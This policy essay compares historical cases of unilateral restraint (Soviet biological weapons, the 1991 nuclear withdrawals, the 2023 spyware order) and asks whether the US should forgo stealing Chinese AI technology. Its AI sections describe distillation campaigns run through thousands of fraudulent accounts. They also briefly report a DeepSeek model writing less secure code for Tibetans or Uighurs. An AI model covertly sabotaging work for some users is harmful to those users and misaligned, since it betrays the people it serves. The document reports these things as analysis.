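In the early 1970s, at about the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their own biological weapons programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of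 Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### Did American restraint cause the Soviet programme?

The renunciation cannot have started Soviet work on biological weapons, which dated from the 1920s. It might still explain the expansion, but Yuri Ovchinnikov's lobbying is a good alternative explanation. Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet molecular biologist, persuaded the leadership that new genetic techniques could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind in them. His argument would have been at least as persuasive if the Americans had kept their programme.

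Many of the people who ran the Soviet programme also seem to have disbelieved Nixon. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, said after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their weapons work. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing. Alibek had a motive to say this, since his own work looks more defensible if he believed the other side was cheating. But his account is consistent with how hard it is to prove that a secret activity has stopped.

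The US government had also given Moscow some grounds for doubt. According to the historian Raymond Garthoff, the FBI used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. It is not clear whether these reports influenced Soviet leaders. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that a CIA official had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The revelation came too late to explain the Soviet expansion, but it would have strengthened any existing suspicion in Moscow of a trick.

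Soviet leaders might instead have believed Nixon and seen a chance to be the only power with such weapons, though there is little direct evidence for this. The programme made sense to its supporters whether they thought they were getting ahead of the Americans or keeping up with them, so it would probably have gone ahead whatever Nixon had done.

American restraint may have made the Soviet programme easier to hide. Washington had decided that biological weapons were of little military use, so it had less reason to hold out for inspections, and the treaty gave Moscow a respectable cover. But if Washington had insisted on serious inspections, the Soviet Union would probably have refused them and run the same programme without a treaty.

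The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States stopped making such weapons, and it gained an arsenal that the Americans no longer had. It probably gained little else, because it never used the weapons against the United States and could not openly threaten to use weapons it denied having. The United States did not resume production even after Yeltsin's admission, partly because it still had nuclear weapons.

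### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield. Gorbachev replied on 5 October. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) calls the American measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to do something comparable.

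| | What Bush announced | What Gorbachev announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground forces** | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
| **Ships and attack submarines** | Remove tactical nuclear weapons, destroy some and store the rest | The same |
| **Long-range bombers** | Take them off alert | The same |
| **Long-range missiles** | Take those due for elimination under the new START treaty off alert | Take 503 off alert |
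| **Nuclear tests** | No change | Stop for a year |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) quotes Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council, as saying that a very small group prepared the announcement in just three weeks. Moscow and America's close allies heard about it only hours beforehand. According to Koch, only the proposals for talks between the two governments and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty, required reciprocity. The United States would carry out the rest whatever Gorbachev did.

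Bush's approach resembled Osgood's method of announcing a step and inviting a response, but his first step was much larger than Osgood advised. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch calls this the country's largest reduction in so short a time.

### Why both governments wanted the cuts

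The National Security Archive (2016), which published the declassified records, found that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. By then, American interests had moved closer to Gorbachev's. Germany had united and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved, so American artillery shells in Germany could reach little except friendly territory.

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 also raised a new worry about Soviet weapons. Thousands of small warheads were scattered across republics that were about to become independent, and neither Bush nor Gorbachev wanted to lose track of them. The Soviet Union had less than three months left, and a treaty might have taken years.

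Gorbachev also wanted the cuts, so 1991 may not be a pure case of reciprocity. But despite his earlier proposals, he had not withdrawn these weapons unilaterally, and his announcement followed Bush's almost item by item. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes his response as eager. Bush's offer probably determined when Gorbachev acted and how far he went, and may have helped him overcome objections from his military.

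Neither side could check much of this. A satellite can show that bombers are no longer standing ready on a runway, but not whether a bunker still holds artillery shells. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges on tactical weapons as politically binding and non-verifiable. American officials later questioned whether Russia had fully carried out its pledges, and Russia kept far more tactical weapons than the United States. Still, both countries made very large cuts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* takes them as evidence that governments can reduce nuclear arsenals without first negotiating a treaty.

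The restraint has since weakened without formally ending. Russia said in 2023 that it had moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus. That December, Congress told the Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, the kind of weapon Bush had removed.

### What the 2023 spyware order bars

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell for breaking into other people's phones and computers. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. According to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), the FBI ran a trial of Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and the Drug Enforcement Administration was reportedly using Graphite, a rival product from Paragon Solutions, in 2022.

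When President Biden restricted the government's use of spyware on 27 March 2023, officials disclosed that Pegasus had also infected the phones of at least 50 US government employees abroad, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025).

The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) forbids an agency to use commercial spyware if the agency determines that it poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreigners. A product may be a security risk if, for example, a foreign government has used it to break into American officials' devices. It may carry a risk of misuse if a foreign government has used it, or another of the vendor's products, to intimidate journalists or dissidents. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has dealt with the problem, for example by cancelling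 the customer's contract.

Before an agency uses any commercial spyware, one of six senior officials must certify that it poses neither risk. The agency's head must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait up to seven days. The same six officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, and the order exempts testing and research.

The order covers only spyware that companies sell, so the NSA and CIA can still use hacking tools they build themselves. The United States therefore gave up little, and much of what it gave up was risky to use. Israel's defence ministry must approve all of NSO's contracts, and experts told The Washington Post that this might let Israel see what American agencies were doing with the software. That risk gave the United States reason to avoid such a product even if every other government kept buying it.

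Foreign governments can read the order but cannot easily check whether agencies obey it, because agencies report to the national security adviser and the intelligence assessment they must consult is classified.

### Did other governments change their conduct?

The order was partly meant to encourage international norms, and other governments soon endorsed the idea. The UK government's *Efforts to counter the proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware* lists the United States and ten other countries, including Australia, Canada, Denmark, France and Britain, as the original signatories of a joint statement calling for controls. Germany, Japan and four others joined in March 2024. By that September the statement, *Efforts to Counter the Proliferation & Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (2024), had 21 signatories, which did not include Israel, where NSO and Paragon began.

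The governments that signed had not promised to stop buying spyware. *Virtue or Vice?*, a March 2025 report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, mapped servers linked to Graphite spyware and found suspected deployments in Australia, Canada and Denmark, which had all signed. This does not prove that any of the three governments broke its word, but it suggests that they, or agencies in their countries, had not adopted anything like a ban.

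Britain and France led a separate effort, the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code for governments in April 2025. CyberScoop's *Voluntary 'Pall Mall Process' seeks to curb spyware abuses* reported that 21 countries signed at first, supporting steps such as banning vendors that behave illegally. The United States attended the Paris meeting but did not sign there, according to The Record. The update log of the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) shows that the United States endorsed the code later, under the second Trump administration.

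Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights investigator, told Tech Policy Press that the process had moved governments from denying that they used spyware to embracing it. She also thought the code was too vague about what governments must do.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports that a study for Ukraine's parliament found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handled hacking tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany. Their presence is weak evidence about the governments, since a company can operate in a country without selling to its police. The code was also only a year old. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia*, the same study found that 21 of the 31 largest makers operated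 outside the international frameworks.

American penalties have had a more visible effect than the example the United States has set. The Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. NSO openly wants American agencies as customers and has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020. The US government can therefore weaken a spyware company by refusing to buy from it, even if no other government does the same.

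### The order under Trump

In May 2025 officials told The Washington Post that the White House had no plans to rescind the order, though it might modify it later. The administration tested the order's limits that August, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) revived a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden administration had suspended the contract in October 2024, soon after ICE signed it, to check whether it complied with the order.

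By then an American investment firm had bought Paragon. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, called relying on American ownership an "end run" around the order. Ownership should not have settled the matter, because the order also requires agencies to consider whether foreign governments have misused the product. Earlier in 2025 WhatsApp had found that Paragon's spyware had targeted more than 90 of its users, and researchers confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy were among the targets. Paragon cut off its Italian customers, which an agency could count in the company's favour.

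ICE closed out the contract in January 2026, but on 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware. He did not name the tool. According to NPR (2026), he said he had "certified" that it posed no significant risk under the order. But only the Secretary of Homeland Security and five other officials can certify a tool under the order, and the secretary cannot delegate that power to the head of ICE. Unless one of the six also certified the tool, ICE did not follow the order's procedure.

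In May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). That left unclear which spyware Lyons had approved. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), wrote to ICE on 23 July asking for the reports the order requires. His staff had been requesting information since December but had received no substantive answer.

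The administration has also eased some of the pressure on spyware companies. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, which The Record called a stark reversal of Biden's policy. NSO has hired David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. But NSO was still trying to get off the trade blacklist in May 2026, and Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, counted no removals from the list in the first half of the year. As of mid-2026 the order had not been revoked, and ICE claimed to comply with it, but Congress could not verify that.

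### Why the results differed

The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, which was legally binding, but the Soviet and then Russian governments carried out much of a nonbinding pledge to match the nuclear withdrawals. Legal commitment therefore does not explain the difference. Verification does not explain it either, since neither the treaty nor the pledge provided for inspectors.

The biggest difference was probably what Soviet leaders already wanted. In 1991 Gorbachev had his own reasons to get rid of small nuclear weapons, and secretly keeping them all would have left him with the danger he was trying to reduce. In 1972 the Soviet military and its scientists wanted biological weapons, and they could hide the work in vaccine plants. The governments that signed the spyware statements were somewhere in between. They disliked the abuse of spyware, but many wanted to keep the tools,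 so they endorsed the American position but changed little.

In all three cases, the United States kept other means of responding, so it could misjudge how other states would act without serious harm. It kept its nuclear deterrent when it gave up biological weapons, its long-range missiles when it withdrew battlefield nuclear weapons, and its own hacking tools when it restricted commercial spyware. This helps to explain why the Soviet biological programme, though huge, did so little harm to American security. A state that gave up its only means of responding would be taking a much greater risk.

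These three cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how likely one side's restraint is to draw a response. They are well known partly because each led to something people could write about, such as a treaty or a dramatic announcement. A limit that nobody noticed, like Stimson's before Yardley published, is much less likely to be recorded. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, and the clearest success came when one of the two governments was about to disappear.

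## What American rules allow against foreign AI developers

The 2023 spyware order left American agencies free to use hacking tools they build themselves, and a promise not to steal Chinese AI technology might be just as narrow. Current rules already forbid American agencies from stealing a foreign company's secrets to help an American competitor, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. The promise would mainly stop agencies from taking a Chinese developer's unpublished secrets for national security purposes, which current rules allow.

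### What there is to steal

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are the most immediately useful thing to steal. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a congressional committee that a thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities without paying to train it, and can use it immediately. Stolen training methods often take much more effort to use, since the thief still needs engineers, data and computing power.

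A chip design is further still from a working product. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, likewise argues that the machines that print the most advanced chips are hard to build even from stolen designs, and that keeping them running takes decades of experience.

A lab's plans and private assessments of its models could show what the next model will be able to do and who will use it, though they would not help a thief build anything.

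A developer can collect a model's outputs, the answers it gives, without breaking into anything. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can pass on particular skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

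### The American lead and China's open models

The strongest models in late 2026 are American. In April, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind, while Mahmood cited an average gap of seven months since 2023. The gap may have changed since then. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) described China as catching up. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

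A leader in AI has less to gain from copying a rival's models, and American developers can often get Chinese models for free. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, explained that many top Chinese models have open weights, which developers can download, adapt and run on their own computers. Qwen and DeepSeek's models are among the most popular. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen.

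American researchers can therefore study these models without stealing them. Lohn cites a finding by CrowdStrike, an American security company, that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. But in April outsiders could not freely test Mythos, an Anthropic model, and Lohn thought China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

| | What the United States can get openly | What theft might add |
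|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Many leading Chinese models | Unreleased models, or versions adapted for the military |
| **Training methods** | Detailed technical reports | Unpublished techniques and training data |
| **Chip designs** | Finished chips, if it can buy them | Designs in development and production problems |
| **Plans and assessments** | Public announcements | Warning before a release or a military use |
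| **Outputs** | Answers from any model it can download | Answers from models that are not public |

### The accusations of February 2026

In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin by going through other companies' services, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

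Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through companies that resell it. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000.

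Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, account records and, in some cases, other companies' observations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google also reported an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

The companies had good access to the evidence, but they also had a stake in the outcome because the Chinese labs compete with them. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. It also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that AI labs routinely use on their own models.

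It is harder to say how much the Chinese labs gained. Mahmood argues that distillation would naturally keep China a steady few months behind, while independent research probably would not. But a country with fewer chips that learns from published research might also trail by a fairly constant margin. Chan thinks the campaigns were serious but do not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have published genuine innovations. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article calling for American penalties, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

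### Washington's memorandum and Beijing's reply

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies about who was doing it and how, help them coordinate, develop better defences with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios thought models built on such "fragile foundations" might prove unreliable.

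The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar, and said that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting when distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitment.

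Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", not as directed by Beijing.

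China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that distillation is a common, neutral technique and that the United States was applying double standards to protect a monopoly. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports the ministry's claim that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but said it was willing to discuss AI on equal terms.

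The ministry was right that distillation is ordinary, but its comparison is only partly fair. Opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban is different from using a model that its maker released for others to build on, and the ministry's answer did not address the false accounts.

### Proven theft and disputed copying

The evidence for the theft of Google's secrets is firmer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including information on how Google ran its AI data centres. According to Mahmood, an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the theft, and Ding meant it to benefit China's national AI programme.

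The case did not involve a stolen model. Mahmood also cites a 2025 report in which insiders said they believed foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. That is much weaker evidence than a conviction, though a successful theft could easily go unnoticed.

No similar ruling settles whether distillation through disguised accounts is theft. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a lab that trains on them this way can break its contract. But Lohn told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that it was unclear whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibited the practice.

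Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the computer fraud law fits better than the trade secrets law, because the Chinese labs used fraudulent credentials to get past access limits. A trade secrets case would have to show that answers a company sells to millions of customers are secret. The article also acknowledges a charge of hypocrisy, since American labs trained their own models on material collected from the internet.

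In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract American models' abilities, and would let the president impose sanctions on them. Because the bill treats disguised distillation as a national security threat, the government could penalize companies for it without first settling whether it counts as theft of trade secrets.

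These distinctions affect what a promise not to steal would cover. China could promise not to steal weights or trade secrets and still argue that distillation was allowed, much as its 2015 promise on hacking left it free to recruit employees.

### Three cases under the current rules

Executive Order 14086 sets the main rules for an American agency. Collection must be necessary and proportionate, serve a permitted objective, and not aim to give American companies a competitive advantage.

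| What the agency does | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Copies a Chinese lab's weights to judge a military threat | Yes, if this is necessary and proportionate |
| Passes the lab's training method to an American company to help it compete | No |
| Intercepts the lab's executives' messages for warning of a threat | Yes, if the threat falls within a permitted objective |

**Copying the weights.** If the NSA learned that a lab had built an unreleased model for the Chinese army, it could copy the weights and test how well the model plans attacks or finds flaws in American software. The order allows agencies to study foreign military forces, and the ban on commercial theft does not stop them from collecting a company's secrets for national security. A purely commercial lab might also qualify if its models reach the army. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts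 for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But if the lab had already published the weights, the NSA would have trouble justifying a break-in.

The agency might then want help from American AI engineers, whose employers may sell to both the military and the public. Burton's worry about weapons contractors also applies to them, because engineers who have studied a competitor's model cannot easily forget what they learned.

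An agency may not steal a cheaper way of training models to help OpenAI or Google compete with Chinese developers. It also may not copy the method for a military assessment and later hand it to American companies, because American officials have long said that they do not give companies intelligence to make them more profitable. Using the method in a system built for American forces would probably be allowed, even though the contractor might benefit elsewhere.

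The agency can still help American companies defend themselves. It could tell Anthropic that a lab was about to open thousands of accounts through a particular reseller, the kind of information Kratsios promised to share. But a warning that MiniMax was about to switch its traffic to a new Claude model might also reveal which skills MiniMax wanted for its next product. Defence becomes harder to separate from commercial help as the warnings get more detailed.

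The NSA read the messages of Huawei's founder, and the current order would still allow an agency to read a foreign AI executive's messages for a suitable purpose. The agency might want to know whether a lab was preparing a cyber attack, helping the Chinese army or using smuggled chips. A senior American official said in February that the United States believed DeepSeek had used such chips. An agency could not read the messages just to tell an American competitor the lab's prices or release dates.

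The executives would get some protection from the order's limits on keeping personal information, but they could not use its complaints procedure because China is not an approved country.

If a CIA officer instead recruited an engineer to carry the weights out of the building, the older policy against commercial spying would apply rather than the order.

### The memorandum of June 2026

Two months after Washington accused China of copying American models, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", including how other countries use and govern AI. Its definition of the technology includes chips, data centres, training data, models and their security measures, so the order covers almost everything an agency might steal from a Chinese lab.

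The order neither specifically calls for theft nor rules it out. Analysts could meet much of it by reading Chinese technical papers and testing downloaded models. But it does not make theft conditional on China stealing first, or require American agencies to stop if China stops.

The memorandum addresses threats to "economic security, and strategic competitiveness" as well as to national security. Its economic concerns come close to what the trade secrets rule prohibits. A Chinese lab that undercuts American companies on price might threaten American competitiveness without threatening anyone's safety. An agency could reasonably study that lab to advise the president, but could not give the lab's secrets to the companies losing business.

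The memorandum does not mention Executive Order 14086 or repeat the ban on commercial theft, but it requires agencies to follow applicable law. It rescinds only an earlier memorandum on AI, National Security Memorandum-25, and the guidance issued under it. The ban therefore appears to remain in force, but the memorandum does not explain how it applies to AI companies that are also national security suppliers. The White House wants more such companies, since it tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers and to help AI developers protect their technology.

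### What remains classified

The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by September. The annex could limit spying on foreign labs or permit particular operations. Under Executive Order 14086, the intelligence director's civil liberties officer should have assessed whether the new priority was likely to lead to prohibited collection, but the public cannot see that assessment. The president can also add permitted objectives in secret.

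The public record does not show which Chinese AI labs American agencies are spying on, or whether those agencies have ever copied an unreleased Chinese model. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there has been none. The NSA had entered Huawei's servers by 2010, but the public learned of it only in 2014, through Snowden's documents.

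## Should the leading AI power refrain from theft first?

The United States would probably give up less than China would by promising not to steal AI technology. American developers have the stronger models and can download many of the Chinese ones. This makes it easier for the United States to go first, but it also gives China little reason to follow.

### Unequal payoffs

The earlier prisoner's dilemma assumed two equal states. For AI theft, suppose instead that each year the leader gains 0.5 if it steals from the follower and loses 6 if the follower steals from it. The follower gains 5 if it steals from the leader and loses 0.5 if the leader steals from it. Each cell below gives the leader's result, then the follower's.

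| | Follower steals | Follower refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader steals** | −5.5, +4.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| **Leader refrains** | −6, +5 | 0, 0 |

Refraining lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.5, whatever the follower does. The leader would gladly accept that loss if it ended the follower's theft, because its payoff would rise from −5.5 to 0. But the follower gets 4.5 from mutual theft and 0 from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to match the leader's restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

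Playing many rounds does not solve this, because the leader can barely hurt the follower by stealing again. The follower's result would fall only from 5 to 4.5, so it also gains only 0.5 when the leader stops. Britain likewise gained little in 1930 from the closing of the Cipher Bureau, since it was already reading American cables.

The leader still loses little by trying. If it refrains for a year and gets no response, it loses 0.5. If the follower then matches it for ten years, the leader gains 5.5 a year, or 55 in all. On these numbers, even a 1 per cent chance of such a response would justify going first. But unless something else changes the follower's interests, the chance may be zero.

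The follower's gain is especially hard to estimate. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI are mixed. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese developers are trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough for many jobs. Beijing also blocks American models and worries that foreign AI may carry its designers' views or hidden triggers. But leading models are starting to give attackers an advantage in hacking, and their developers hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws.

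Stolen weights are also of limited use without computers to run them. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together have about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. A follower with so few chips might gain less than 5 from a model it could not offer widely.

### What could give the follower a reason to stop

The next table shows how four changes would affect the follower. The follower gets 0 if both sides refrain, so it prefers mutual restraint to any negative result.

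| Change | Follower's result if only it steals | Follower's result if both steal | Leader's cost of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | +5 | +4.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sanctions:** a 60% chance each year of a penalty of 8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Better security:** one theft in five succeeds, and trying costs the follower 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **A narrower lead:** each side gains 2.5 by stealing and loses 4 to theft | +2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
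| **Fear of dangerous AI:** the follower thinks its theft adds 6 points to the chance of a disaster costing it 100 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Sanctions carry an expected penalty of 4.8, slightly more than the follower gains from mutual theft. The follower would therefore accept a deal in which each side refrained only as long as the other did. But the penalty is slightly less than the follower gains by stealing from a leader that has stopped for good, so the follower would still steal if the leader's restraint were unconditional.

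Washington may not be able to impose penalties that large. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* argues that 15 years ago the West could perhaps have forced China to reduce its theft, but that it no longer has the leverage. It points out that China can now threaten to restrict exports of strategic minerals. The 2015 promise shows that a threat of sanctions can produce a commitment, though not necessarily one that lasts.

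**Better security** that let only one theft in five succeed would cut the leader's average loss from 6 to 1.2, even if the follower never agreed to anything. This makes security the most dependable of the four changes, but it is difficult to achieve. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper about the race to build AI that matches human abilities, describes five security levels, the highest of which means that a developer can withstand the most capable states. It puts AI companies at level two or three and says they are very unlikely to reach four or five within a few months. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, some experts believe that nobody can currently use commercial security products to defend internet-connected systems against nation states.

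Lohn suggests that Congress require AI developers to show that they can protect their technology before they get help with energy, data centres and regulation. This would give companies a reason to spend more on security than their commercial interests require.

When the lead is narrower and the two sides have similar amounts to gain and lose, they face a prisoner's dilemma again, and a lasting bargain becomes possible. But the leader then gives up 2.5 a year by refraining from theft, instead of 0.5. In this example, the leader gives up the least by refraining when the follower is least likely to do the same.

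Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, sees the narrowing US lead as a reason to reconsider American restraint. In *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025), he calls a rule against stealing commercial secrets a "wasting asset" because it is worth less to the United States each year as other countries catch up. But the narrowing lead also gives China more to gain from an agreement, a conclusion Baker does not draw.

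A follower that feared an AI catastrophe enough would refrain from theft whatever the leader did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a related choice, whether to break an agreement not to race for advanced AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose that winning the race is worth 2, losing is worth 0 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If detection is slow and the first state to cheat has a 90 per cent chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement is worth. If quick detection reduces that 90 per cent to 50 per cent, cheating is worth only 0.8, which is less.

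It is less clear that fear would stop theft in particular. A government that worried about careless AI development might think it safer to steal a model that a rival had already tested than to rush its own.

### The case for going first

Diane Snyder, a former CIA officer quoted by ITIF, argued in 1997 that the United States would gain little from industrial espionage because it had the most advanced technology. She wrote that the secrets it took "may have already been stolen from us" and that the diplomatic risks would be substantial.

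ITIF thinks this argument has weakened because China has overtaken the United States in a number of industries. But it reached a similar conclusion about AI when it considered a hypothetical case in which American agencies took DeepSeek's source code and gave it to American labs. The code's value would probably not have outweighed the risk of retaliation and the damage to America's claim that it competes by the rules. Much of what surprised investors about DeepSeek in January 2025 was already visible in open technical discussions.

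Even Americans who want a tougher response to Chinese theft seldom ask to steal Chinese models in return. Mahmood urges the government to "go on offense", but four of his five recommendations would improve security at American companies, and the fifth is an intelligence assessment of Chinese AI. Jensen, in *Protecting Our Edge*, told a House subcommittee that the United States should consider offensive cyber operations and planting bad data to make stolen technology less useful. A promise not to steal could still allow such sabotage. Baker wants to experiment with stealing commercial secrets, but his proposal covers industry in general, and its first customers would probably be defence contractors.

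Restraint might also help with prosecutions. Jensen wants intelligence agencies to collect evidence of state-directed theft that prosecutors and allied governments can use in court. An American jury would probably convict a thief whatever the NSA had done, but allies might be less willing to join in penalties if a leak showed that the agency had copied an unreleased Chinese model. This is an inference from Jensen's proposal, since he does not call for restraint, and the covert action he suggests could cause the same embarrassment.

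It is uncertain whether American restraint would lead to a wider norm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi greatly helped the G20 to adopt a similar rule. But both governments made that promise, and China did so under pressure. Baker writes that only the United States has sworn off commercial espionage, and that even allies such as France and Israel routinely face accusations of spying for their companies.

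A rule against stealing model weights might attract more support because it would not depend on the American distinction between spying for security and spying for companies. A French or Chinese developer is unlikely to care whether a soldier or a competitor stole its weights. But none of these writers proposes that the United States adopt such a rule as a first step.

Theft can also spread dangerous models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that someone can compress, smuggle out or retrain a single copy of a model's weights. An agency that steals a model therefore gives criminals and third governments another place to steal it from, and Snowden showed that the NSA cannot always keep its own secrets.

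For now, this is mainly a reason to stop theft from American labs, since their models are more capable and Chinese labs publish many of their own. It will apply to both sides if China becomes more secretive. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. After the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss how to keep models away from "nonstate actors". That aim gives each government some reason not to want extra copies in circulation.

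### Would restraint calm a rival?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. A state that races may convince its rival that the only alternative to racing is to fall under the winner's power. The rival may also conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible.

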